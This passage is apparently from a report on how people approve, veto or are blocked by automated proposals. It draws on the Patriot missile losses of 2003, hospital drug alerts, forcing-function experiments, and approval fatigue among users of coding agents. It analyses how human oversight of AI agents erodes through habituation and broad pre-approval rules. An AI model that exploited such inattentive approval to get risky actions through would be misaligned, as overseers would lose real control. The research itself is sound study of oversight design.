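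| Form | If the person is busy or silent | Main danger in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nothing happens | A needed action comes late, or she agrees without reading |
| Veto | The machine acts | A wrong action goes ahead before she has understood it |
| Block | Her own action does not go ahead | A patient waits for treatment, or she gives any reason that works |

How much the default matters depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, *L* the harm done by carrying out a wrong proposal, and *M* the harm done by not carrying out a right one. If the person stays silent, a veto does less harm than consent when

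*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *M*

If the machine is wrong one time in ten, the operator's silence should count as approval unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as failing to take a right one. Silence may therefore be enough for firing at an incoming missile, but probably not for deleting a company's files, because the deletion can usually wait.

A veto is also hard to time, because a person who objects early has little evidence that anything is wrong but may run out of time by waiting for more. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this kind of supervision a dilemma. They studied it with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using rules for a future system in which aircraft would set more of their own flight paths and controllers would manage only the exceptions.

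### Agreeing without noticing the problem

Consent seems the safest form because the machine does not act until a person agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice problems before they agree. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a conflict. Either the clearance set incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

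Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Suppose a pilot approves a descent to 10,000 feet, and the computer also deletes a speed limit that she entered earlier. She checked the altitude before approving, and it was correct. She had no reason to check the speed, because the clearance didn't mention it, so she approved the descent without agreeing to the deletion.

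Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it will do next. More time would help with the poor feedback only if the display showed everything that was about to change. They see a particular risk in plans to send clearances to aircraft as digital messages.

### Choosing a missile

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, had the same worry while designing controls for a new Tomahawk cruise missile. Operators would be able to redirect the missile in flight when an urgent target appeared, and a single strike could include as many as 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain feared that an operator who only had to approve the computer's choice of missile would skip the reasoning needed to judge that choice.

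In a simple paper version of the task, 64 students each saw a table of missiles and targets and circled the missile to redirect. In one trial the table also ranked three candidate missiles, using circles shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

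Students decided faster with the ranking, and were just as fast when it was wrong. The ranking made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but students with a wrong ranking made significantly more errors than those with a right one. The problem itself may have caused some of those extra errors, because these students also had to combine the intelligence with the table. The experiment had no approval step, since the computer never proposed to act.

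The designers still dropped the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would find every missile with the fuel and warhead for the job, and the operator would choose among them unaided. This avoids asking operators to approve choices they haven't thought through, but it gives up the extra speed.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot, an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, can work by consent or by veto. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, urged caution about automatic mode as early as 1992.

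During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. The Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this type of missile were far too broad, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

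As a safeguard, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the subordinate units were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

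The standby setting had worked as an approval step, but the officer did not realise this order would count as approval. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot missile defense system's performance in Iraq. Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, at least eight of them successfully. But the system's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, and in Iraq the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

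There were 11 engagements in total, counting the two losses and the nine missiles. On these figures, the rule for silence makes automatic mode the better choice unless shooting down a friendly aircraft does more than 4.5 times as much harm as letting a missile through. But the threshold depends on the number of enemy missiles. If there had been only two, with the same number of friendly flights, half of the engagements would have been mistakes and the threshold would have been 1.

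Operators also need the skill to use a veto. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, compared with the minute in the British account of the Tornado. Hawley believes such a system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained, whatever the rules require. The Army has since added oversight of firing decisions and now teaches operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that it had not made training much longer.

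### A block that worked too well

Hospitals have tried to stop dangerous prescriptions with alerts. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) note in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* that these alerts had produced modest results because prescribers seldom responded to them. In a separate trial, Strom's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near-mandatory block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination makes bleeding much more likely, though some patients need both drugs.

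HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes a study that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of two warnings about a drug combination that included an antibiotic. In one group, a pop-up window blocked the order unless the clinician recorded that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or phoned the pharmacist. The other group had the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the combination.

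The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5 percent). But four patients in the block group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* in International Business Times. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine, the university's health organisation, reports that the delays harmed none of the four.

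The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from half of the clinicians would be unethical.

The trial's early end does not show that the block did more harm than good. At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each known delay. The block was worthwhile if a delay did less than 21 times as much harm, on average, as letting one of those orders through. We can't tell from the trial whether it was, because the main measure was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. The trial does show that a block fails when a doctor gives up on the order or is called away, because her patient then goes without the drug until somebody notices.

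### How often clinicians override alerts

Most alerts are easier to dismiss. The 2024 meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* notes that prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts, even though the alerts can be useful. Override rates can exceed 90 percent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

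Alerts can be useful even when doctors often override them, and an override may be a reasonable response. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6 percent) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. They were putting off the decision rather than rejecting the advice, though the study's count can't show how often they followed through.

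Clinicians override alerts less often when the alerts are based on the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of them. Nearly all the overrides (845 of 882) were for patients who had taken such painkillers before, so the doctor may have known that the patient tolerated them. For patients who hadn't, clinicians overrode only 4 percent. The rate was also 4 percent in emergency care, which suggests that hurried doctors don't always dismiss alerts, but this is based on only 75 alerts.

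### How approval becomes a habit

Overriding an alert and approving a machine's request are opposite responses, but both let work continue. In each case, people see many messages that turn out not to matter, and clicking them away becomes automatic. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated signal habituation.

Suppose a person handles 100 requests a day and 1 in 200 is bad. A bad request comes every two days on average, and about 61 percent of days have none. If she reads each request for ten seconds, she spends about 17 minutes a day reading, or 33 minutes for every bad request. She would make the right decision 99.5 percent of the time if she approved everything unread.

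She therefore gets little practice at refusing, and even less once she starts to skim. She refuses one request every two days if she catches every bad one, but only one every 40 days if she catches one in twenty. Unless somebody tells her about the ones she missed, bad requests will seem much rarer to her than they are, and she will have even less reason to read carefully.

Skimming can also be sensible. A ten-second check that catches 60 percent of bad requests is worth the time only if 0.005 × 0.6 × *L* is greater than 10, where *L* is the harm done by a bad request, measured in seconds of her time. The harm has to exceed about 3,300 seconds, or 56 minutes of work. Skimming is therefore reasonable for a request that could only damage a temporary file, but not for one that could wipe a database. Once skimming becomes a habit, she may treat both requests the same way.

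### Approving what an AI agent does

Users of coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent if only 1 request in 200 were bad.

Better evidence comes from a test in which a research firm hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The participants did not know the study was about approvals. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests, which is the pattern habituation would produce.

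The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Still, the effect is large, and it fits Yan's experiment with standing rules, where participants approved most of the unwanted actions that went through.

Users also find ways to stop the requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some system commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. An agent that needs consent also stops working whenever its user is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that frequent requests keep people from leaving a large task to run unattended, and that some developers turn off the checks for that reason.

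### Fewer and riskier requests

The most direct remedy is to require approval only for actions that could do real damage. Suppose software could safely approve 90 of the 100 daily requests and pass the other ten, including all the bad ones, to a person. Then 1 in 20 of the requests she saw would be bad, and reading them all would take her less than two minutes a day. Checking a request would be worthwhile whenever a bad one could lose her more than about six minutes of work, instead of 56.

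Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to rarer and weightier questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take single actions. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous, but they must at least be reading them. TechTarget describes a review of strict blocks in hospitals, in which one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the blocks to how rarely they appeared.

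The weakness of this remedy is that nobody looks at what the software lets through. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent). At that rate, for the person with one bad request every two days, the software would miss one about every 18 days. If she reviewed everything herself and did as well as the testers, she would miss one every two or three days. The software is clearly better here, though a fair comparison would also count how much harmless work it holds up.

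People can still make the highest-stakes decisions. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the automated check for all of his coding, but he reads each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out.

### Adding a second person

If one reviewer catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, two who work independently should catch about 25 percent, which is still low. Real reviewers may not be independent. The first may relax because someone else will look, and the second may hardly read a request if they know a colleague has already approved it. Cummings cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and recommends involving as few people in a decision as possible.

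Making one person answer for the result may help more. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Those who had to justify their strategies and results followed wrong advice less often, missed fewer problems and performed better overall.

A second check adds little if it rarely catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of them. Adding human review of every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

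A second person is more useful if she knows something the first doesn't. After the drug trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals kept their older arrangement, in which a pharmacist calls when a clinician orders both drugs. A pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the combination and suggest another drug, which a pop-up window can't do. However, under this arrangement clinicians dropped only 13.5 percent of the orders within ten minutes. The researchers didn't count later changes, so the true figure could be higher if many clinicians changed a prescription after that.

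### Evidence from another source

A reviewer who sees only the machine's own account can check it for consistency but can't tell whether it is true. Before firing, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked by sending the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. But the computer had already used the missing reply as one of its reasons for classifying the aircraft as hostile, so the crew's check repeated part of the computer's work.

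The Tornado didn't reply because its equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. It might still have answered an older, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The British inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

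For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a list of the files a command will delete, produced by the file system rather than the agent. For a prescription, it might be a recent blood test. This check takes longer than clicking to approve, so it suits the few requests left after software has handled the routine ones.

Sometimes there is no time for approval. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had its own view of the airspace, took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every launch then needed consent from someone outside the battery with better information. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for getting consent to be practical, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot could have engaged, so the rule was never tested.

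## Asking people to decide or give reasons before they see the advice

A decide-first step asks people for their own answer before they see the machine's proposal, because by the time they are asked to approve a proposal, it may already have shaped what they think. In the trauma room, the aid could hide its recommendation until the physician had entered "transfuse" or "don't transfuse". After seeing the advice, she could keep her answer or change it.

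In related designs, the aid can delay its advice so that the physician starts thinking about the case while she waits, or give advice only if she asks for it. It can also show the advice at once but require her to say what might be wrong with it before she accepts. Researchers call all of these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

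These designs are meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first answer. Researchers also use the term for yes-or-no decisions, where a person can't move partway from the first answer but can fail to move at all. A physician who sees "transfuse" before she has thought about the case starts from the machine's answer. If she answers first, she starts from her own judgement, and she has to look at the child's findings to form it. But she may then cling to a wrong first answer that the aid could have corrected.

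### Swapping ingredients

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient three times in four. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the picture, so a participant who looked carefully could catch the mistake.

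Two designs showed the advice immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one had participants choose a swap themselves and then let them revise it, one made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and one made them click a button to see it. Another version had no AI. Each participant tried two designs.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately chose its wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with immediate advice and 27 percent with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered only about half of the accuracy lost with immediate advice. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to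 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The forcing designs did not improve decisions overall. Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them and 56 percent with immediate advice. Participants did much better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72 to 67 percent in those cases. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

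Buçinca and colleagues report that people least liked and trusted the designs that reduced overreliance most. People also did best with these designs when the AI was wrong. The average ratings were close, though. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with the forcing designs, a difference that could be due to chance. But they found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

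Participants also answered four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 percent among the half who enjoyed it more. In the other half, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both halves improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient to replace, so many people in the second half may have noticed the AI's mistake and then chosen a poor replacement.

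The half of participants who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the other half rated the two about the same. So the people who benefit most from deciding before they see the advice may be the ones who complain about it.

### Experts who keep their first answer

Professionals may hold on to their first answers more firmly than online workers, who have little reason to defend a guess about carbohydrates. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

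The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60 percent. Findings just above and just below that threshold are almost equally likely to be real, so any jump there in how often radiologists reported them must come mainly from the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 points for those who answered first. Answering first therefore reduced the flags' influence, as intended.

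Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less influenced by it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, those who answered first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, which was far more often, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. Overall accuracy was 90 percent for those who answered first, 91 percent for the others and 94 percent for the AI alone. The study included too few radiologists to be sure of any of these differences.

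Radiologists who answered first revised only 5 percent of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI. They also seemed less inclined to consult a colleague about a disagreement. The clinicians in the transfusion experiment, many of whom had answered before the late recommendations appeared, rarely changed their answers either.

Asking people to answer first helps only if they remain willing to switch, as an invented example shows. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and an aid is right in 80. Each case has two possible answers, and the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. They will disagree in 38 cases, and the aid will be right in 24 of those. If she switches to the aid's answer in 5 percent of the disagreements, whether or not the aid is right, she will finish with 70.5 correct answers, barely more than she would get alone. If she switches in half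 of the disagreements where the aid is right and a tenth of those where it is wrong, she will finish with 80.6, slightly more than the aid.

In six of the 100 cases, the physician and the aid make the same mistake. Because she answered first, she may take the aid's agreement as independent support for her answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a paper on AI advice in pathology, calls this false confirmation and warns that time pressure may make it worse.

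The radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each image in both groups, despite the common worry that answering first slows people down. Some took about a minute and others more than six, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate delay. The order also made little difference for findings that needed immediate treatment. Radiologists reported 67 percent of the flagged ones when the flags came first and 65 percent when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into these findings anyway.

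### Arguing with the advice

Answering first makes little sense when the AI's output is a long document, because the person would have to write her own version. She can still question the document before she accepts it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI-written plans. Their 214 participants completed five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or picking out the main themes in product reviews. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had put a wrong step in one plan, left a step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered questions about the plan and then judged the work again.

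One group had to work out what the AI had assumed about the project when it chose a particular step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it did not make the work more mentally demanding. Adding the question about a failed step didn't help further and may have done harm. Participants still thought the failed-step question was more helpful, much as the helicopter pilots preferred the route display that misled them. The question about assumptions may have worked better because a reader can compare an assumption with her own instructions, while an imagined failure gives her nothing definite to check. Each plan had a different kind of error, so the experiment can't show which errors the question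 helps people find.

Some people see the evidence against an aid's advice and follow the advice anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes this deference from simply failing to look at the evidence. Answering before seeing the advice should help a physician who wouldn't otherwise have examined the findings, but it may do little for one who examines them, reaches the right answer and then gives it up because she assumes the computer knows better.

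Jovchevski and colleagues recommend prompting people to consider why the aid gave its advice, what the alternatives are and what it may have overlooked. They also recommend warning people when there is a specific reason to doubt the advice. They base these recommendations on a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that such prompts are unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide.

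Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if only people who overrule the aid must justify themselves, following it becomes the easier choice. The prescribing software that blocks an order until the doctor explains it is designed to create this imbalance. A hospital that wanted to reduce overreliance could ask physicians for a reason whether they follow the aid or overrule it, but this would add work to every case.

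### Treating aliens against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that, unlike those on ingredients, X-rays and plans, were designed to test what happens under a deadline. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking them to medicines, so finding the best medicine was a logic puzzle.

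The best medicine earned one point, a second-best medicine that worked but covered fewer symptoms earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so it earned 70 percent of the available points. It also gave a step in its reasoning, which participants could check against the rules. The researchers counted a participant's final answer as overreliance if it matched wrong or second-best advice.

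One group saw the advice together with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two versions and puzzles without advice, and a fourth group had no AI. To create time pressure, the researchers put two countdown clocks on the screen. One showed the time left in the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, plus 20 seconds for revising an answer. The second clock turned orange and then red, but participants could keep working after it ran out.

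In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the clocks. When advice came first, overreliance was 51 percent without the clocks and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). When people answered first, overreliance was 37 percent without the clocks and 42 percent with them. Accuracy was again similar for the two orders. With the clocks, people earned 72 percent of the points when advice came first and 75 percent when they answered first.

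The design probably hid some of the effect of time pressure, because people who had worked a shift with the clocks kept up their faster pace in later shifts without them. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked a single 20-minute session, with or without the clocks.

| | Points earned | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clocks | 66% | 86 | |
| No AI, clocks | 51% | 44 | |
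| Advice first, no clocks | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, clocks | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first, no clocks | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Answer first, clocks | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed, no clocks | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| Mixed, clocks | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without the clocks, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or overreliance. With the clocks, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, but they overrelied more, at 59 percent versus 44 percent. They also overrelied significantly more than people who saw the advice first without the clocks. Accuracy still did not differ significantly between the two orders.

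A 15-point gap in overreliance reduced accuracy so little partly because only 40 percent of the recommendations were not the best option, and half of those still earned half a point. People who saw the advice first may also have followed more of the good recommendations.

The better order depends on whether other patients are waiting. At the speeds in the table, a participant would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first, earning roughly 22 points, and about 22 puzzles by answering first, earning roughly 17. With a long queue, advice first is clearly better. With a single patient, answering first takes 14 more seconds and improves the result by perhaps two points in 100. By the rule for deciding whether a check is worth the time, answering first is worthwhile only if a wrong treatment does as much harm as about 12 minutes of delay. That may well be true of a transfusion, but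 the two-point gain could be due to chance.

The puzzles may also understate the benefit of answering first. They were unfamiliar and required careful thought whether people answered before or after seeing the advice. A physician who has seen hundreds of similar patients may instead decide on instinct unless something stops her.

### Who should answer first

Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. Most people stayed in the same group from the first half of a session to the second. Only the group that overrelied less did better with the AI than both unaided people and the AI alone.

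The people who received a random mix of advice solved some puzzles with the advice shown first and others by answering before they saw it, so the two orders could be compared for the same people. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the overreliers scored 55 percent when the advice came first and 70 percent when they answered first, though answering first took longer. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same in both orders and were faster with the advice first. On hard puzzles, the other participants scored about the same in both orders and were also faster with the advice first.

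A likely explanation is that people who over-rely on advice stop working on the task once they see it, so answering first makes them do work they would otherwise skip. People who check the advice anyway already do that work, and can use the AI's explanation to do it faster, so answering first takes them longer and helps them little.

The researchers looked for these differences after the experiment, and each comparison probably rests on only about two dozen people. To use them, a hospital would also have to find out which of its physicians rely too much on advice. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance poorly. People's earlier behaviour predicted it better, but to measure that behaviour, the hospital would have to show physicians advice it knows to be wrong. It could do this in training sessions based on past patients, though physicians may be more careful in training than on a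 busy night.

### Hurry favours whichever answer came first

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied how long people had to decide whether to follow an AI's prediction. The 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a class, after they had practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85 percent accurate. They saw the AI's prediction together with the student's details and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would notice.

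Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25, so overreliance fell from 52 to 33 percent. They rejected only about 10 percent of the other predictions however long they had, which suggests that the extra time helped them spot errors and didn't just make them more sceptical. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The researchers' estimate is compatible with a gain of 2 to 27 percentage points over the extra 15 seconds.

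In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) asked participants to solve spatial problems or estimate quantities before seeing an AI's suggestion and giving a final answer. They separately limited the time for the first answer and the time for the final one. Participants generally kept their first answers, but they followed the AI more often when they had more time for the final decision. Shortening the time for the first answer had different effects depending on the task.

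Together, the two studies suggest that time pressure makes people stick with whichever answer came first. They rely too much on the machine when it answers first, and too little when they have already given their own answer.

The alien experiments fit this account less well. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, overreliance rose from 36 to 44 percent under time pressure, although the rise may be due to chance. If hurry made people stick to their first answers, overreliance should have fallen. The time pressure applied to both the first answer and the final one, and people who had rushed their first answer may have been more willing to give it up.

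Adding a decide-first step without extending the deadline leaves less time to consider the advice. If a physician has 30 seconds and spends 25 of them on her own answer, she has five left for the advice and will probably ignore it, so the aid the hospital paid for would change almost nothing.

### Slowing people only when the aid is likely to be wrong

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Rastogi and colleagues had already worked out a version of this idea for people who have a fixed amount of time to divide among many cases. They consider a situation where extra time improves decisions when the aid's confidence is low but worsens them when it is high, because people talk themselves out of good advice. The best policy in that situation is to spend the minimum time on high-confidence cases and the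 rest on the others.

They tested the policy with 479 participants on 40 new students. Participants knew three facts about each student that the AI didn't, such as weekly study hours, so they had something to contribute. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second group had the same limits and also saw whether the confidence was high or low. Two more groups had about the same total time, spread evenly or at random, and a fifth group worked without the AI.

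The policy helped only when people knew the reason for it. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, participants who could see the confidence were right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent in the other groups with AI. People working alone were right in 61.8 percent of those cases, so slowing people down recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overall accuracy was 61 or 62 percent in all five groups.

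No group saw the AI's confidence without the change in time limits, so the improvement may have come from the confidence label rather than the extra seconds. Participants who got the varying limits without an explanation agreed with the AI less often than others did when its confidence was high. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants underrated the AI because they got extra time only on its weakest cases.

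Selective slowing works only if the aid can identify its doubtful answers. Suppose an aid advises on 100 patients and is wrong about 10. Suppose also that answering first takes 14 seconds longer and cuts overreliance by 15 percentage points, as in the second alien experiment.

| Who has to answer first | Errors in the aid's advice to them | Extra time | Errors prevented | Time per error prevented |
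|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients' physicians | 10 | 1,400 seconds | 1.5 | 933 seconds |
| Physicians of 20 patients, chosen well | 7 | 280 seconds | 1.05 | 267 seconds |
| Physicians of 20 patients, chosen at random | 2 | 280 seconds | 0.3 | 933 seconds |

Asking people to answer first only in well-chosen cases keeps most of the benefit and takes a fifth of the time that asking in every case would. Choosing cases at random is no more efficient than asking every time. If the aid is more confident when it is wrong, as some language models are, using its confidence to choose cases is worse than choosing at random. The table also doesn't count good advice that people reject after answering first.

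For the AI that predicted students' results, confidence was only a moderately good guide to accuracy. The AI was right in about half of its low-confidence cases and 70 percent of its high-confidence ones. Six of its 16 errors came with high confidence, and participants had only 10 seconds to catch them.

The aid also needs a way to estimate whether the person is likely to do better than it would. People working alone were right on only 29.8 percent of the AI's high-confidence errors, so more time might not have helped much. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting reoffending in which Noti and Chen used past decisions to judge whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right, and showed the AI's advice only when the AI was more likely to be right. This improved decisions overall, but it required records of how both had done on similar cases, which a hospital with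 a new aid would not have.

An aid's confidence level also doesn't show how long a patient can wait. Confidence may be lowest for the sickest patients, so a rule based only on confidence could cause the longest delays for the patients most harmed by waiting. The aid would also need some measure of urgency, or a way for the physician to skip the step.

Finally, slowing some decisions can change how people handle the rest. Without time pressure, participants for whom the timing of advice varied at random overrelied more on advice shown before they answered than participants who always saw it first. This difference disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because hurried people already overrelied so much. But a physician who has learned that the aid makes her answer first when its confidence is low may assume that advice shown without that step is safe. If the aid mistook poisoning for bleeding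 with high confidence after a chemical leak, it would show her "transfuse" before she had answered.

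## Whether organisations keep slower designs when they are in a hurry

A physician usually can't decide whether the aid makes her give her own answer before it shows its advice. The hospital buys the aid, chooses its settings, and decides how many people work each shift and how quickly they must see patients. Any of these decisions can undo a safeguard that worked in an experiment, where researchers made sure participants went through every step.

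An organisation that chooses a decision aid by asking users which design they prefer may never adopt one that keeps them in charge. The helicopter pilots preferred the display that misled them, and people gave low ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An organisation that does adopt a good design can still drop it later.

### How a safeguard can disappear without being abolished

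Suppose an office has 30 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and a rule that one of them must examine every proposal a computer makes. With 100 proposals a day, they can spend 144 minutes on each. If managers raise the target to 1,000 a day, that falls to about 14 minutes, and if they then cut the staff to ten reviewers, it falls to less than five. Somebody still approves every proposal, so an auditor would find that the office had followed its rule throughout.

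Managers can also keep the approval step but remove the features that make people think before approving. They might shorten a 30-second wait to five seconds, or stop requiring people to give reasons. Each change saves a measurable amount of time, but the errors that people then miss are hard to count.

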